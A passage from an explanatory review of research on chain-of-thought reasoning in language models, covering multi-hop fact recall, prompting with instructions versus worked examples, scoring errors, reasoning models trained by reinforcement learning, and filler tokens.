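The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities and on 273,600 two-hop questions. They built all the questions from 38,000 "practised" facts. The model saw the other 2,000 only as single facts. It learned all the single facts, and the researchers then tested it on new two-hop questions.

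| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near zero |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near zero |

The logit lens showed that by layer 5 the bridge entity had a high probability at the position of the first relation. In the layers above, the probability of the final answer began to rise at the position of the second relation. Early in training, by contrast, the answer appeared before the bridge entity was clear, which suggests that the model had simply memorised the training questions.

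An unpractised first fact did little harm because the network learned to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it. The researchers showed this by replacing the bridge entity's state at layer 5 with its state from another fact about the same entity. As training went on, this replacement left the answer unchanged more often, and accuracy on new questions rose at the same time.

The model could not use an unpractised second fact because it had learned that fact only in its lower layers. For a single-fact question, those layers look up the answer and the upper layers only convert it into a word. For a two-hop question, the upper layers must do the second lookup, and they learn to do this only for facts that served as a second hop in training. Blocking attention in layers 6 to 8 confirmed the difference, barely affecting single-fact questions but reducing accuracy on two-hop questions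 to nearly zero.

The couples Balesni and colleagues used for testing appeared in training only as single facts, which corresponds to the last row of the table. This account predicts that direct answers about them will be at chance level. Facts about John Lennon, by contrast, may have served as second hops many times in pretraining.

The researchers largely removed the obstacle by making the upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four, so the network in effect ran the same four layers twice. Accuracy then rose to 97% when only the second fact was unpractised. Accuracy was 79% on real facts from Wikidata, written in ordinary language. This supports Subramani's suggestion that looping helps a model answer multi-hop questions directly.

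### What writing the name changes

When the model writes "John Lennon", the name enters the next pass at the first layer. The early layers process it like any other name in the text, producing the kind of state that Shi had to insert by hand. This state forms early enough that the second lookup can happen in the lower layers, which have learned the fact even if the upper layers haven't.

Sending the name back to the first layer matters as much as having the right name. LEGIBLE's training did not work when it taught a late layer to match the form a name has when it first enters the network, presumably because the name had skipped the layers that normally process it.

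If this account is right, stating a step will add little when the model already has a usable representation of the intermediate entity. Claude 3.5 Haiku already had one of Texas, so writing "Texas" could not have improved its answer about Dallas. The model processes a wrong name the same way as a right one. When the researchers inserted California, it gave California's capital.

Writing the name may also help in ways that inserting a state does not. In Qwen2.5, naming the entity in the question gave 34% accuracy, while inserting its state gave 20%. Naming the entity makes the question simpler and gives every layer access to the name from the start. But putting the name in the question isn't quite the same as having the model write it, so these figures only approximate the effect of a stated step.

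### Arithmetic and long chains

Many useful steps do not name an entity. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When the model is asked how it got the answer, its explanation is the standard method of carrying the 1. Writing out that method before answering would therefore replace the network's usual steps with a different procedure, and the evidence on bridge entities can't show how much this helps.

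Longer chains of facts are also harder to explain. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected. On four-hop questions in Llama, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. If the network had the answer before the first intermediate result, it cannot have worked through the hops in order.

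Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall likely answers from the question as a whole and that later layers select among them. If so, some correct answers to long questions are closer to educated guesses than to reasoning. But models can be trained to work through the hops in order. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), models trained on invented questions with up to four hops handled the earlier hops in shallower layers and the later ones in deeper layers.

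Bridge entities also do not explain why filler raises the accuracy of direct answers in some recent models, since filler such as counting to 300 does not put a bridge entity such as "John Lennon" back into the first layer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, lists benefits of written steps beyond looking up an entity, including better generalisation to unfamiliar problems and fewer errors carried from one step to the next.

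Most of this evidence comes from small models that anyone can download. Shi's largest has 14 billion parameters, and the network with practised and unpractised facts has only eight layers. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can answer some four-step questions directly. They may find each entity earlier, hold it in a more usable form, or run the same layers more than once. Their developers could use patching to test these possibilities.

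## Must the model be shown worked examples?

An intermediate inference such as "John Lennon" can help only if the model writes it, and many models answer immediately unless the prompt leads them to reason first. Either an instruction or a set of worked examples can do this. Wei and colleagues always used examples, so their work left open whether examples were necessary.

The answer depends partly on how developers trained the model. A base model has had only pretraining and continues whatever text it receives. An instruction-tuned model has had further training in following requests, often on data that include worked solutions.

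### One question, four prompts

The table shows four prompts for the same invented question.

| Condition | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Direct | Dana buys 3 boxes of 6 muffins and gives away 5. How many are left? The answer is |
| Instruction only | Dana buys 3 boxes of 6 muffins and gives away 5. How many are left? Let's think step by step. |
| Example with an answer only | Omar buys 5 packs of 4 pens and loses 2. How many are left? The answer is 18. Dana buys 3 boxes of 6 muffins and gives away 5. How many are left? |
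| Example with steps | Omar buys 5 packs of 4 pens and loses 2. How many are left? 5 packs of 4 make 20 pens, and 20 − 2 = 18. The answer is 18. Dana buys 3 boxes of 6 muffins and gives away 5. How many are left? |

The correct answer is 13. Real experiments often use eight examples.

A worked example can do three things. It can get the model to state an intermediate step, because a model that has just read a worked solution is likely to write another. It can show the model what form the step should take, such as one short sentence followed by "The answer is", which a scoring program can easily find. It can also teach a method that the model lacks. Dana's question needs no new method, since any recent model can multiply and subtract. If the question used an invented operation, the model could learn it only from the prompt.

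If telling a model to reason in steps works as well as showing it worked examples, the model only needed to be told. The model also did not learn its method from the examples if those with faulty reasoning work as well as those with sound reasoning.

### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima and colleagues tested all four kinds of prompt on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

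| Prompt | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Instruction only | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Eight examples with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Telling the model to reason in steps, without showing it examples, produced about four-fifths of the accuracy gain from examples with steps (61.0 of 75.3 points on MultiArith and 30.3 of 38.3 on GSM8K). Examples without steps raised accuracy far less, so most of the improvement came from the written reasoning rather than the examples.

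Examples with steps still beat the instruction by 14 points on MultiArith and 8 on GSM8K. Some of that gap may arise because a worked example shows the model where to start and stop. With only the instruction, the model sometimes rephrased the question instead of solving it, or reached the right answer and then kept going and changed it to a wrong one. Two examples made little difference on GSM8K, where the model scored 41.3% with them.

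The instruction also helped on other tasks with several steps. Accuracy at joining the last letters of four words rose from 0.2% to 57.6%. The instruction brought little or no gain on simpler word problems, and accuracy on CSQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

The wording made a large difference, and the phrase has to be one that reasoning would naturally follow. On MultiArith, beginning the answer with "First," scored 77.3%, almost as high as "Let's think step by step", but "Let's think" scored only 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both close to the direct score.

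Worked examples from the wrong task can work less well than the instruction. When the examples showed commonsense reasoning, the model scored only 27.0% on MultiArith. On AQuA, it did nearly as well with the same examples (31.9%) as with the instruction (33.5%). AQuA is about algebra, but its questions are multiple-choice, like those in the examples. Kojima and colleagues conclude that models mostly use examples to infer the format of the answer.

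### Examples with faulty reasoning

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested how much the reasoning in the examples matters by rewriting it to make no sense. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The sound version adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The faulty version says that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer of 39.

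They used the same GPT-3 model as Kojima and colleagues, on 800 questions from GSM8K and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts. The Bamboogle score gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K (%) | Bamboogle (score out of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Sound reasoning | 48.5 | 45.2 |
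| Faulty reasoning | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Reasoning in scrambled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Reasoning unrelated to the question | 11.0 | 23.9 |

The paper reports that faulty examples achieve over 80–90% of the performance of sound ones, but that figure includes what the model scores without any steps. Faulty examples kept about 73% of the gain from sound ones on GSM8K and 76% on Bamboogle, so sound reasoning still accounted for roughly a quarter of the gain.

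The model did not copy the faulty reasoning. When it reached the right answer, its steps were almost always sound. On Bamboogle it named the correct intermediate entities about as often after faulty examples (44.4%) as after sound ones (45.2%). But after examples whose reasoning had nothing to do with the question, 15 of the 20 chains that the researchers read were also irrelevant. The examples seem to have prompted the model to write relevant steps in a sensible order, which it could already do.

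In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) made smaller changes to the examples and tested them on the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. In the sports task, which Wei and colleagues also used, the worked step names the player's sport and the sport the action belongs to.

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K (%) | Sports (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers only | 10.1 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary steps | 27.4 | 93.7 |
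| Placeholders in place of numbers or activities | 25.7 | 92.1 |
| Wrong sums or wrong sports | 24.4 | 46.0 |
| Equation or bare pattern, without the text around it | 10.0 | 74.1 |
| Odd word order ("With 5 toys, Shawn started") | 23.2 | 68.3 |

On GSM8K, worked examples with Greek letters in place of numbers worked nearly as well as the originals, and examples with wrong sums such as 5 + 3 = 7 lowered accuracy by only 3 points. But examples containing only equations, without words, did not improve accuracy, much as Wei and colleagues had found with LaMDA.

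The sports task is an exception to the claim that faulty examples do little harm. When the step in the examples named the wrong sport, PaLM scored 46%, which is worse than guessing and 25 points lower than with no steps. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the model may have been actively producing wrong answers. A wrong sum in an arithmetic example leaves the general approach intact, but comparing the two sports is the entire inference in a sports example, so one that calls a sentence plausible although the sports don't match may teach the reverse of the rule. The content of the examples clearly mattered for this short factual step, which resembles naming John Lennon.

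### Steps that appear without a prompt

If examples mainly trigger reasoning that a model can already do, the same reasoning might appear without them. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, tested this by giving base models only a question. The usual method of generating an answer picks the most probable token at each step. They instead started one answer from each of the ten most probable first tokens, then continued each in the usual way.

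When asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, Google's PaLM 2 Large normally answered "odd". When its response started with a less probable first token, it wrote "1964, an even year", stating the intermediate fact and using it correctly without any instruction or example.

To choose among the ten answers without knowing which was right, they measured the model's confidence. For each token of the final answer, they subtracted the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one, then averaged the differences. The two answers about Cage that gave his birth year scored 0.95 and 0.98, and the others scored no more than 0.21. Choosing the most confident answer raised accuracy from 57% to 95% on these birth-year questions and from 34.8% to 63.2% on GSM8K. Having ten attempts does not explain most of the GSM8K gain, since a vote over ten ordinary random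 samples scored only 40.6%.

PaLM 2 had therefore learned from pretraining how to solve many of these problems in steps, but it rarely started its answers that way. The prompt "Let's think step by step" worked even better, with 75.1% accuracy on GSM8K.

This worked less well on artificial tasks. Accuracy at tracking a coin rose from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. PaLM 2 could find correct reasoning when the solution took one or two steps, but struggled with three or more. On multi-step arithmetic, it tended to calculate from left to right and ignore the order of operations. Wang and Zhou think worked examples teach the model more in such tasks. In a puzzle about who is lying, for instance, the usual examples show the model how to record whether each person is lying before moving on to the next.

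### Stacking blocks

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) examines whether a model can learn a method from examples. Its main test uses Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a model must list the moves that rearrange some blocks. In the easiest version, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The model only has to find the bottom block and then add the others in turn.

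They also tested three tasks with simpler rules, two of which Wei and colleagues had used. The table gives results for GPT-4 Turbo. The Blocksworld figure with examples comes from prompts whose examples show how to build a single stack.

| Task | Direct (%) | Instruction only (%) | Examples with steps (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tracking coin flips | 56.4 | 95.7 | 98.9 |
| Joining last letters | 10.0 | 52.5 | 51.1 |
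| Arithmetic with nested brackets | 24.1 | 56.1 | 50.4 |
| Blocksworld, single stack | 19.1 | 21.0 | 40.6 |

On the first three tasks, the instruction did about as well as worked examples or better. On Blocksworld it hardly helped, while examples doubled the score. The contrast was larger for GPT-4, which scored 3.8% when answering directly, 5.0% with the instruction and 59.3% with the single-stack examples. It scored about 9% with examples that gave only the finished plans, so most of the gain came from the written steps.

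However, the arithmetic result depends on the prompt. When told in the prompt that every intermediate result would be a single digit, the model scored 69.3% with examples and 42.8% with the instruction.

Stechly and colleagues argue that the models did not learn a general method. The worked examples showed stacks of two and three blocks, and accuracy dropped sharply as the test stacks grew towards 20, although the same procedure works at any height. The researchers' figures don't quite support their further claim that only the most specific examples came near the best score. With examples of a procedure that works for any Blocksworld problem, GPT-4 scored 51.3% and Claude 3 Opus scored 37.1%, well above the 24.5% Claude scored with the single-stack examples. These scores are for the easiest kind of problem, and the researchers found no meaningful improvement from such examples on Blocksworld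 problems in general.

Small errors that add up over a long chain could also cause accuracy to fall with length. To check this, Stechly and colleagues gave five models all 118 possible one-digit operations in their arithmetic task, and every model got every one right. They conclude that the models had failed to learn the procedure. The test is not decisive, though, because a model working through a long expression could still make mistakes in finding the right brackets or copying the rest.

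*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) similarly reports that leading models imitated the style of worked planning examples but often missed the solution. Newer models may need less help with this puzzle. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) includes a summary of a Gemini model's reasoning about a large Blocksworld problem, which lists the seven blocks the model must clear before it can move the one it needs. The paper suggests that the model recognised the towers from prior knowledge of Blocksworld. If so, it already had knowledge that GPT-4 could use only with examples, but one summary cannot show how reliably it plans.

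### A scoring error that favoured examples

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of whether worked examples still help with mathematics. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, two Gemma 2 models and Ministral 8B, plus the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B for comparison. All the models were instruction-tuned, because base models often repeated themselves or ignored the instructions. The questions were the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and 5,000 harder competition problems from the MATH dataset.

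Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and to box its final answer using mathematical formatting. The experiment therefore compares the instruction alone with the instruction plus worked examples, and doesn't test answers given without reasoning first.

Cheng and colleagues first found an error in widely used scoring software. For GSM8K, the software took the last number in a reply as the answer. In one case, a model without examples wrote the correct answer, 6, in the box but mentioned 12 afterwards, so the software recorded 12. Models that had seen examples tended to end with the answer, so the software scored their replies correctly. This made examples look helpful even when the reasoning was no better.

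Prompts without examples scored highest once the software read the number in the box. That first comparison was uneven because the researchers corrected only the scores without examples. In later tests they corrected the scores for all prompts, and examples still did not clearly help strong models. They tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, such as taking the most complex ones or those most similar to the question, and the results were about equal to those without examples, or worse. Changing the number of examples produced only a few improvements of around 0.2 points, or about three questions on GSM8K.

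They also tested what the examples contributed under the old scoring by replacing more and more of their content with "xxx". Accuracy fell in stages, and it returned to the level without examples only when the closing phrase "So the answer is" was replaced too. That phrase contains no reasoning, so it must have affected the form of the answer.

Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, generally worked better than the standard examples. In a few settings they also beat the prompt without examples, but no kind of example did so consistently.

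Weaker models did benefit from examples. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B all became significantly more accurate, even with corrected scoring. Size alone does not explain which models gained, since Qwen2.5 1.5B is much smaller than Llama 2 7B but did best without examples. Cheng and colleagues think newer models have seen so many worked solutions in training that a few more add nothing.

They go further and argue that strong models ignore the examples. In most settings, shuffling the words of the examples or replacing half of them with "XXX" hardly changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models, and Qwen2.5 7B gave the examples little attention while it wrote. But another of their results suggests that the examples do affect what a model writes. Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 questions wrong both times. The examples therefore corrected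 92 wrong answers and made 91 right answers wrong. Together these changes affected 14% of the test questions, but they nearly cancelled out in the total score.

### When examples lower accuracy

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found bigger losses on GSM8K. They tested three small models from 2024, including Mathstral, which Mistral trained for mathematics. The table gives the best result for each kind of prompt, with between 1 and 16 examples. The models often wrote out steps even when given only the question, so the question-only column does not show direct answers.

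| Model | Question only (%) | Instruction only (%) | GSM8K's own solutions as examples (%) | The model's own solutions as examples (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

All three models scored higher with "Let's think step by step" than with examples taken from the dataset, and Mathstral's gap was 12 points. People wrote the solutions in those examples, and Pushkin and colleagues argue that imitating an unfamiliar style distracts a model from the problem. The last column supports this explanation, because examples that the model had written itself did little or no harm, and they raised Llama's accuracy by 3 points over the instruction.

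Scoring could again create a false gain. GSM8K marks each final answer with a special sign, and one scoring method looked for that sign. Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% with one example, because it almost never wrote the sign, and 81.1% with 16. When the researchers asked the model to state its final answer from the same solutions, it scored 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with 16. The additional examples had taught the model to write the sign and had slightly reduced its accuracy.

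Reasoning models can also do worse with examples. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that examples in the prompt lowered the accuracy of its model R1, and advised users to describe the problem directly. *From Harm to Help* (2025) identifies two causes. A model may miss the useful idea in an example, or may copy steps that don't fit the new question. In one case, an example and a question both mentioned the digits 1 to 8. The example split the digits into two groups with sums of around 18 to minimize the difference between two numbers. The question was about divisibility by 22, but the model copied the split without working out what the question required.

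### Base models, instruction-tuned models and unfamiliar tasks

A base model usually needs something to prompt it to state a step, but an instruction can do this without examples. On GSM8K, the instruction to think step by step raised the accuracy of PaLM with 540 billion parameters from 12.5% to 43.0%. Eight examples with steps raised it to 56.9%, perhaps because a base model has had no other training in what a good answer looks like. The evidence on the original GPT-3 is mixed. Kojima and colleagues report large gains from the instruction in its biggest version, but Wang and colleagues found little benefit in preliminary tests, even from examples with steps. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, and today's base models have probably seen far more worked solutions in pretraining.

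For instruction-tuned models and familiar tasks, such as school mathematics, the instruction alone is generally enough. Examples are still useful when a program has to read the answer, though a sentence describing the format may work as well. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) finds that proprietary models gain less from examples than open-source ones, and attributes this to what the stronger models already know. When examples do raise accuracy, their content may not be the reason, since repeating the question helped Claude Opus 4.5 nearly as much on Greenblatt's questions about sums of two facts.

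On unfamiliar tasks, however, even the newest models can gain a great deal from examples. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) has models work out the layout of a network of fruit names and predict which name lies two steps to the right of another. The prompt forbade any explanation, and the examples contained only answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra improved substantially with examples and exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 of them. The model cannot have learned to state a step from these examples, so it must have learned what the task was. The paper does not test whether a clear explanation of the task, or permission to reason in writing, would have helped as much.

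Examples with steps can also show a model which evidence to consider. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) measures how well models rank patients by their risk of dementia, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models averaged 0.552 when they answered without reasoning, 0.563 when told to reason, and 0.648 with worked examples. The measure depends only on the order of the patients, so a better answer format cannot easily explain the gain. Qwen3 8B, which the paper examined more closely, mentioned signs of delirium or other neurological problems in 80% of cases with examples and in 13% without them. When told only to reason, it wrote out steps but left out much of the evidence that the examples taught it to look for.

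A model may also need worked examples when it learned the facts through fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B got the full benefit of naming Russ's spouse before answering only when its training data included worked answers.

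## Models trained to reason: does asking still add anything?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write out its reasoning without any worked solutions, because it rewards any text that leads to the right answer. Most leading models now reason without being asked, so the effect of asking for written steps is no longer the same as the effect of the steps themselves.

### Rewarding only the answer

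*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. The company started with a base model and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A response earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required markers. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

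Training then made the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on the response's advantage,

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the reward for that response, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all of them have the right format. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the correct responses are more often the ones that checked an intermediate result, the model learns to check more often, although no one has shown it how.

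During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common as the model learned to go back over its work. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

DeepSeek's prompt told R1-Zero to reason first and then answer, so the initial 15.6% presumably already included written reasoning. The 62-point gain therefore shows how much training improved the model and its reasoning together, not the effect of stating steps. R1-Zero was given no demonstrations, but it was instructed to reason.

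DeepSeek did use demonstrations for R1, the version it built for general use. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the company first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered accuracy.

### Having the steps and asking for them

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of asking for it. They tested reasoning models with the reasoning section forced to be empty (where they could), in their normal mode, and in their normal mode with the added request to "think step-by-step". Each cell gives accuracy under these three conditions, in that order. Two of the question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, required recalling facts, and the third, MATH,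 consisted of competition mathematics.

| Model | TriviaQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 / 60.1 / 61.2 | 24.6 / 30.7 / 32.0 | 25.9 / 80.9 / 80.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 / 55.1 / 56.1 | 23.1 / 28.0 / 28.7 | 71.6 / 85.8 / 84.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 / 12.7 / 12.8 | 6.8 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 65.5 / 64.9 / 64.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested / 90.8 / 91.5 | not tested / 57.0 / 58.1 | not tested / 90.4 / 91.6 |

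On the recall questions, reasoning added 6.9 points on average and the request added another 0.8. On MATH, reasoning added 55 points for GPT-OSS-20B, while the request made almost no difference. Ma and Hewitt conclude that the request helps with recall but not with mathematics, which these models have already learned to reason about. But GPT-5.2 gained 1.2 points on MATH from the request, more than it gained on either set of recall questions.

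*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of asking models to think step by step on 198 graduate-level science questions, each asked 25 times per condition. Among the reasoning models, the request raised average accuracy by about 3 points for o3-mini and o4-mini and lowered it by about 3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and responses took 20–80% longer. Models not trained to reason generally became slightly more accurate on average, but took 35–600% longer. Their answers also became less consistent, and they sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right. The request made little difference to some of these models, which already wrote out steps by default.

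In these tests, asking a reasoning model for steps raised or lowered its accuracy by a few points at most. The earlier gains of 30 points or more came from models that would otherwise have answered immediately.

### What developers advise

Developers' documentation has changed accordingly. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, advises against chain-of-thought prompts, warning that "think step by step" may not help and can sometimes do harm. It also recommends trying a prompt without examples first. OpenAI now files this guide under its legacy products, but its newer advice is similar. *Using GPT-5.5* recommends describing the desired result and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. It explains that older prompts often specified the process because earlier models needed more help, and that the same detail can make a newer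 model's answers mechanical.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is less opposed to asking, and says that a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a plan written by hand. It also recommends worked examples because, it says, they influence how Claude reasons about similar problems. Asking Claude to think the problem through before answering remains a fallback when a user has switched reasoning off, though some Claude models may decline to write their reasoning in the reply.

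Instead of asking a model to reason, users can now set how much it reasons, using a setting both companies call effort. OpenAI recommends low effort for tasks such as drafting and customer support, medium for most work, and high for difficult debugging and planning. The models also automatically use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. The companies' advice on wording agrees with the experiments, but it is weaker evidence because neither company supports it with accuracy figures.

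### Recalling a single fact

It is less obvious why written steps should help with a question like "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" (Oasis) than why they help with mathematics, because the answer doesn't have to be worked out.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether 13 models failed on such questions because they had never stored the fact or because they could not retrieve it. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to that fact and had it fill in the missing name or date without reasoning. They then asked four questions about the fact without that text. Two followed the direction of the text (for example, where Oasis first played) and two reversed it (for example, who first played at the Boardwalk). A model counted as knowing the fact only if it usually answered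 all four correctly.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning, but only 11–12% with it. By reasoning, the models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. Most of the benefit therefore came from better access to what they had learned.

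Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. The models trained to reason also gave the correct answer to the same question more consistently when they reasoned, so the gain didn't come from more varied guesses.

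These results seem to conflict with those of Sprague and colleagues, who found small gains on knowledge questions. The multiple-choice format of exams such as MMLU may partly explain the difference. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble producing the answer to a reverse question than to a direct one, but could recognise either about as easily among several options. When the options include the answer, the model has less to retrieve by reasoning. The models Sprague and colleagues tested were also older, and most had not been trained to reason.

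### Filler and related facts

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated what reasoning contributes, using models whose reasoning users can switch on and off. It tested them on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and all the EntityQuestions questions follow simple one-fact templates. Reasoning did not help more on the SimpleQA-Verified questions labelled as complex than on the others, but there were too few complex questions to rule out a difference.

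They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original's length. The table gives the chance that a single answer is correct.

| What comes before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Its own reasoning, if all the facts it states are correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

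The last two rows come from a separate part of the study, but if the figures are comparable, filler accounted for roughly 80% of the gain on single attempts. Some of that might have come just from running the model in the mode it was trained to use most. To check, the researchers wrote "Let me think." only once. Accuracy was lower than when it was repeated, so the additional tokens must have helped. This agrees with Greenblatt's results on newer models but differs from the early results with dots, in which Wei and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues found no benefit.

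However, filler never fully matched real reasoning, especially when the researchers gave the model up to 100 attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. To find out what the content of the reasoning added, they extracted its facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. These facts recovered most of the gain from reasoning over many attempts and worked much better than meaningless text of similar length.

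For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. With reasoning switched off, it still answered correctly when the researchers supplied its list of the first nine kings, but it named the seventh king when they supplied filler of the same length. Few people would know the tenth king without counting, as in the example of reciting the digits of π to find the tenth decimal. But on EntityQuestions, where no counting is involved, replacing the full reasoning with the list of facts gave the same accuracy with much less computation.

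The facts also have to be right. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every stated fact was true and 32.2% when at least one was false. Most of this gap exists because models make more mistakes of every kind on hard questions. When Gekhman and colleagues compared responses to the same question, false facts were still associated with wrong answers, but much less strongly. Selecting only responses with true facts raised accuracy by about 3 points on each set (last row of the table). The researchers checked the facts using Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search, so a model working from memory could not easily make the same selection.

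### Training a model to recall

If developers have mostly rewarded reasoning about mathematics and code, models may not have learned the best way to reason about facts. Ma and Hewitt tested this by training GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. An exact answer received 1 point, an answer that contained the right name among other words received half a point, and a badly formatted response lost a tenth of a point.

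Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on new TriviaQA questions from 60.1% to 70.0%, on Natural Questions from 30.7% to 34.9%, and on the multi-hop questions in HotpotQA from 25.5% to 27.6%. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct reasoning worked less well, reaching 63.8% on TriviaQA. Asking the model to think step by step still helped a little after reinforcement learning.

The model's reasoning, though, had hardly changed. Its average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and it did not look consistently better to a reader. The trained model often wrote the correct answer earlier. Training may have made the model better at detecting when it already had the answer, or it may have made the facts easier to retrieve. In the second case, much of the 10-point gain would have little to do with the written steps.

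### Skipping the thinking

A reasoning model usually writes a long thinking section, in which it explores, checks and backtracks, followed by a tidy solution with the final answer. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) skipped the thinking by filling that section with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and letting the model continue. Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on text generated by R1.

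On two sets of theorem-proving problems, the model did as well without the thinking section and used less than a third of the tokens. On the five sets of mathematics and programming problems, the model was usually less accurate without the section on a single attempt, but it caught up when it had many attempts and only one needed to be right.

The paper's most striking result comes from limiting the model to about 700 tokens for each problem. Under that limit, it scored 51.3% on a mathematics competition without the thinking section and 28.9% with it. But the model normally thinks for thousands of tokens, so the researchers were comparing a short solution with a long one they had interrupted near the start. With around 3,500 tokens, thinking gave higher accuracy on single attempts.

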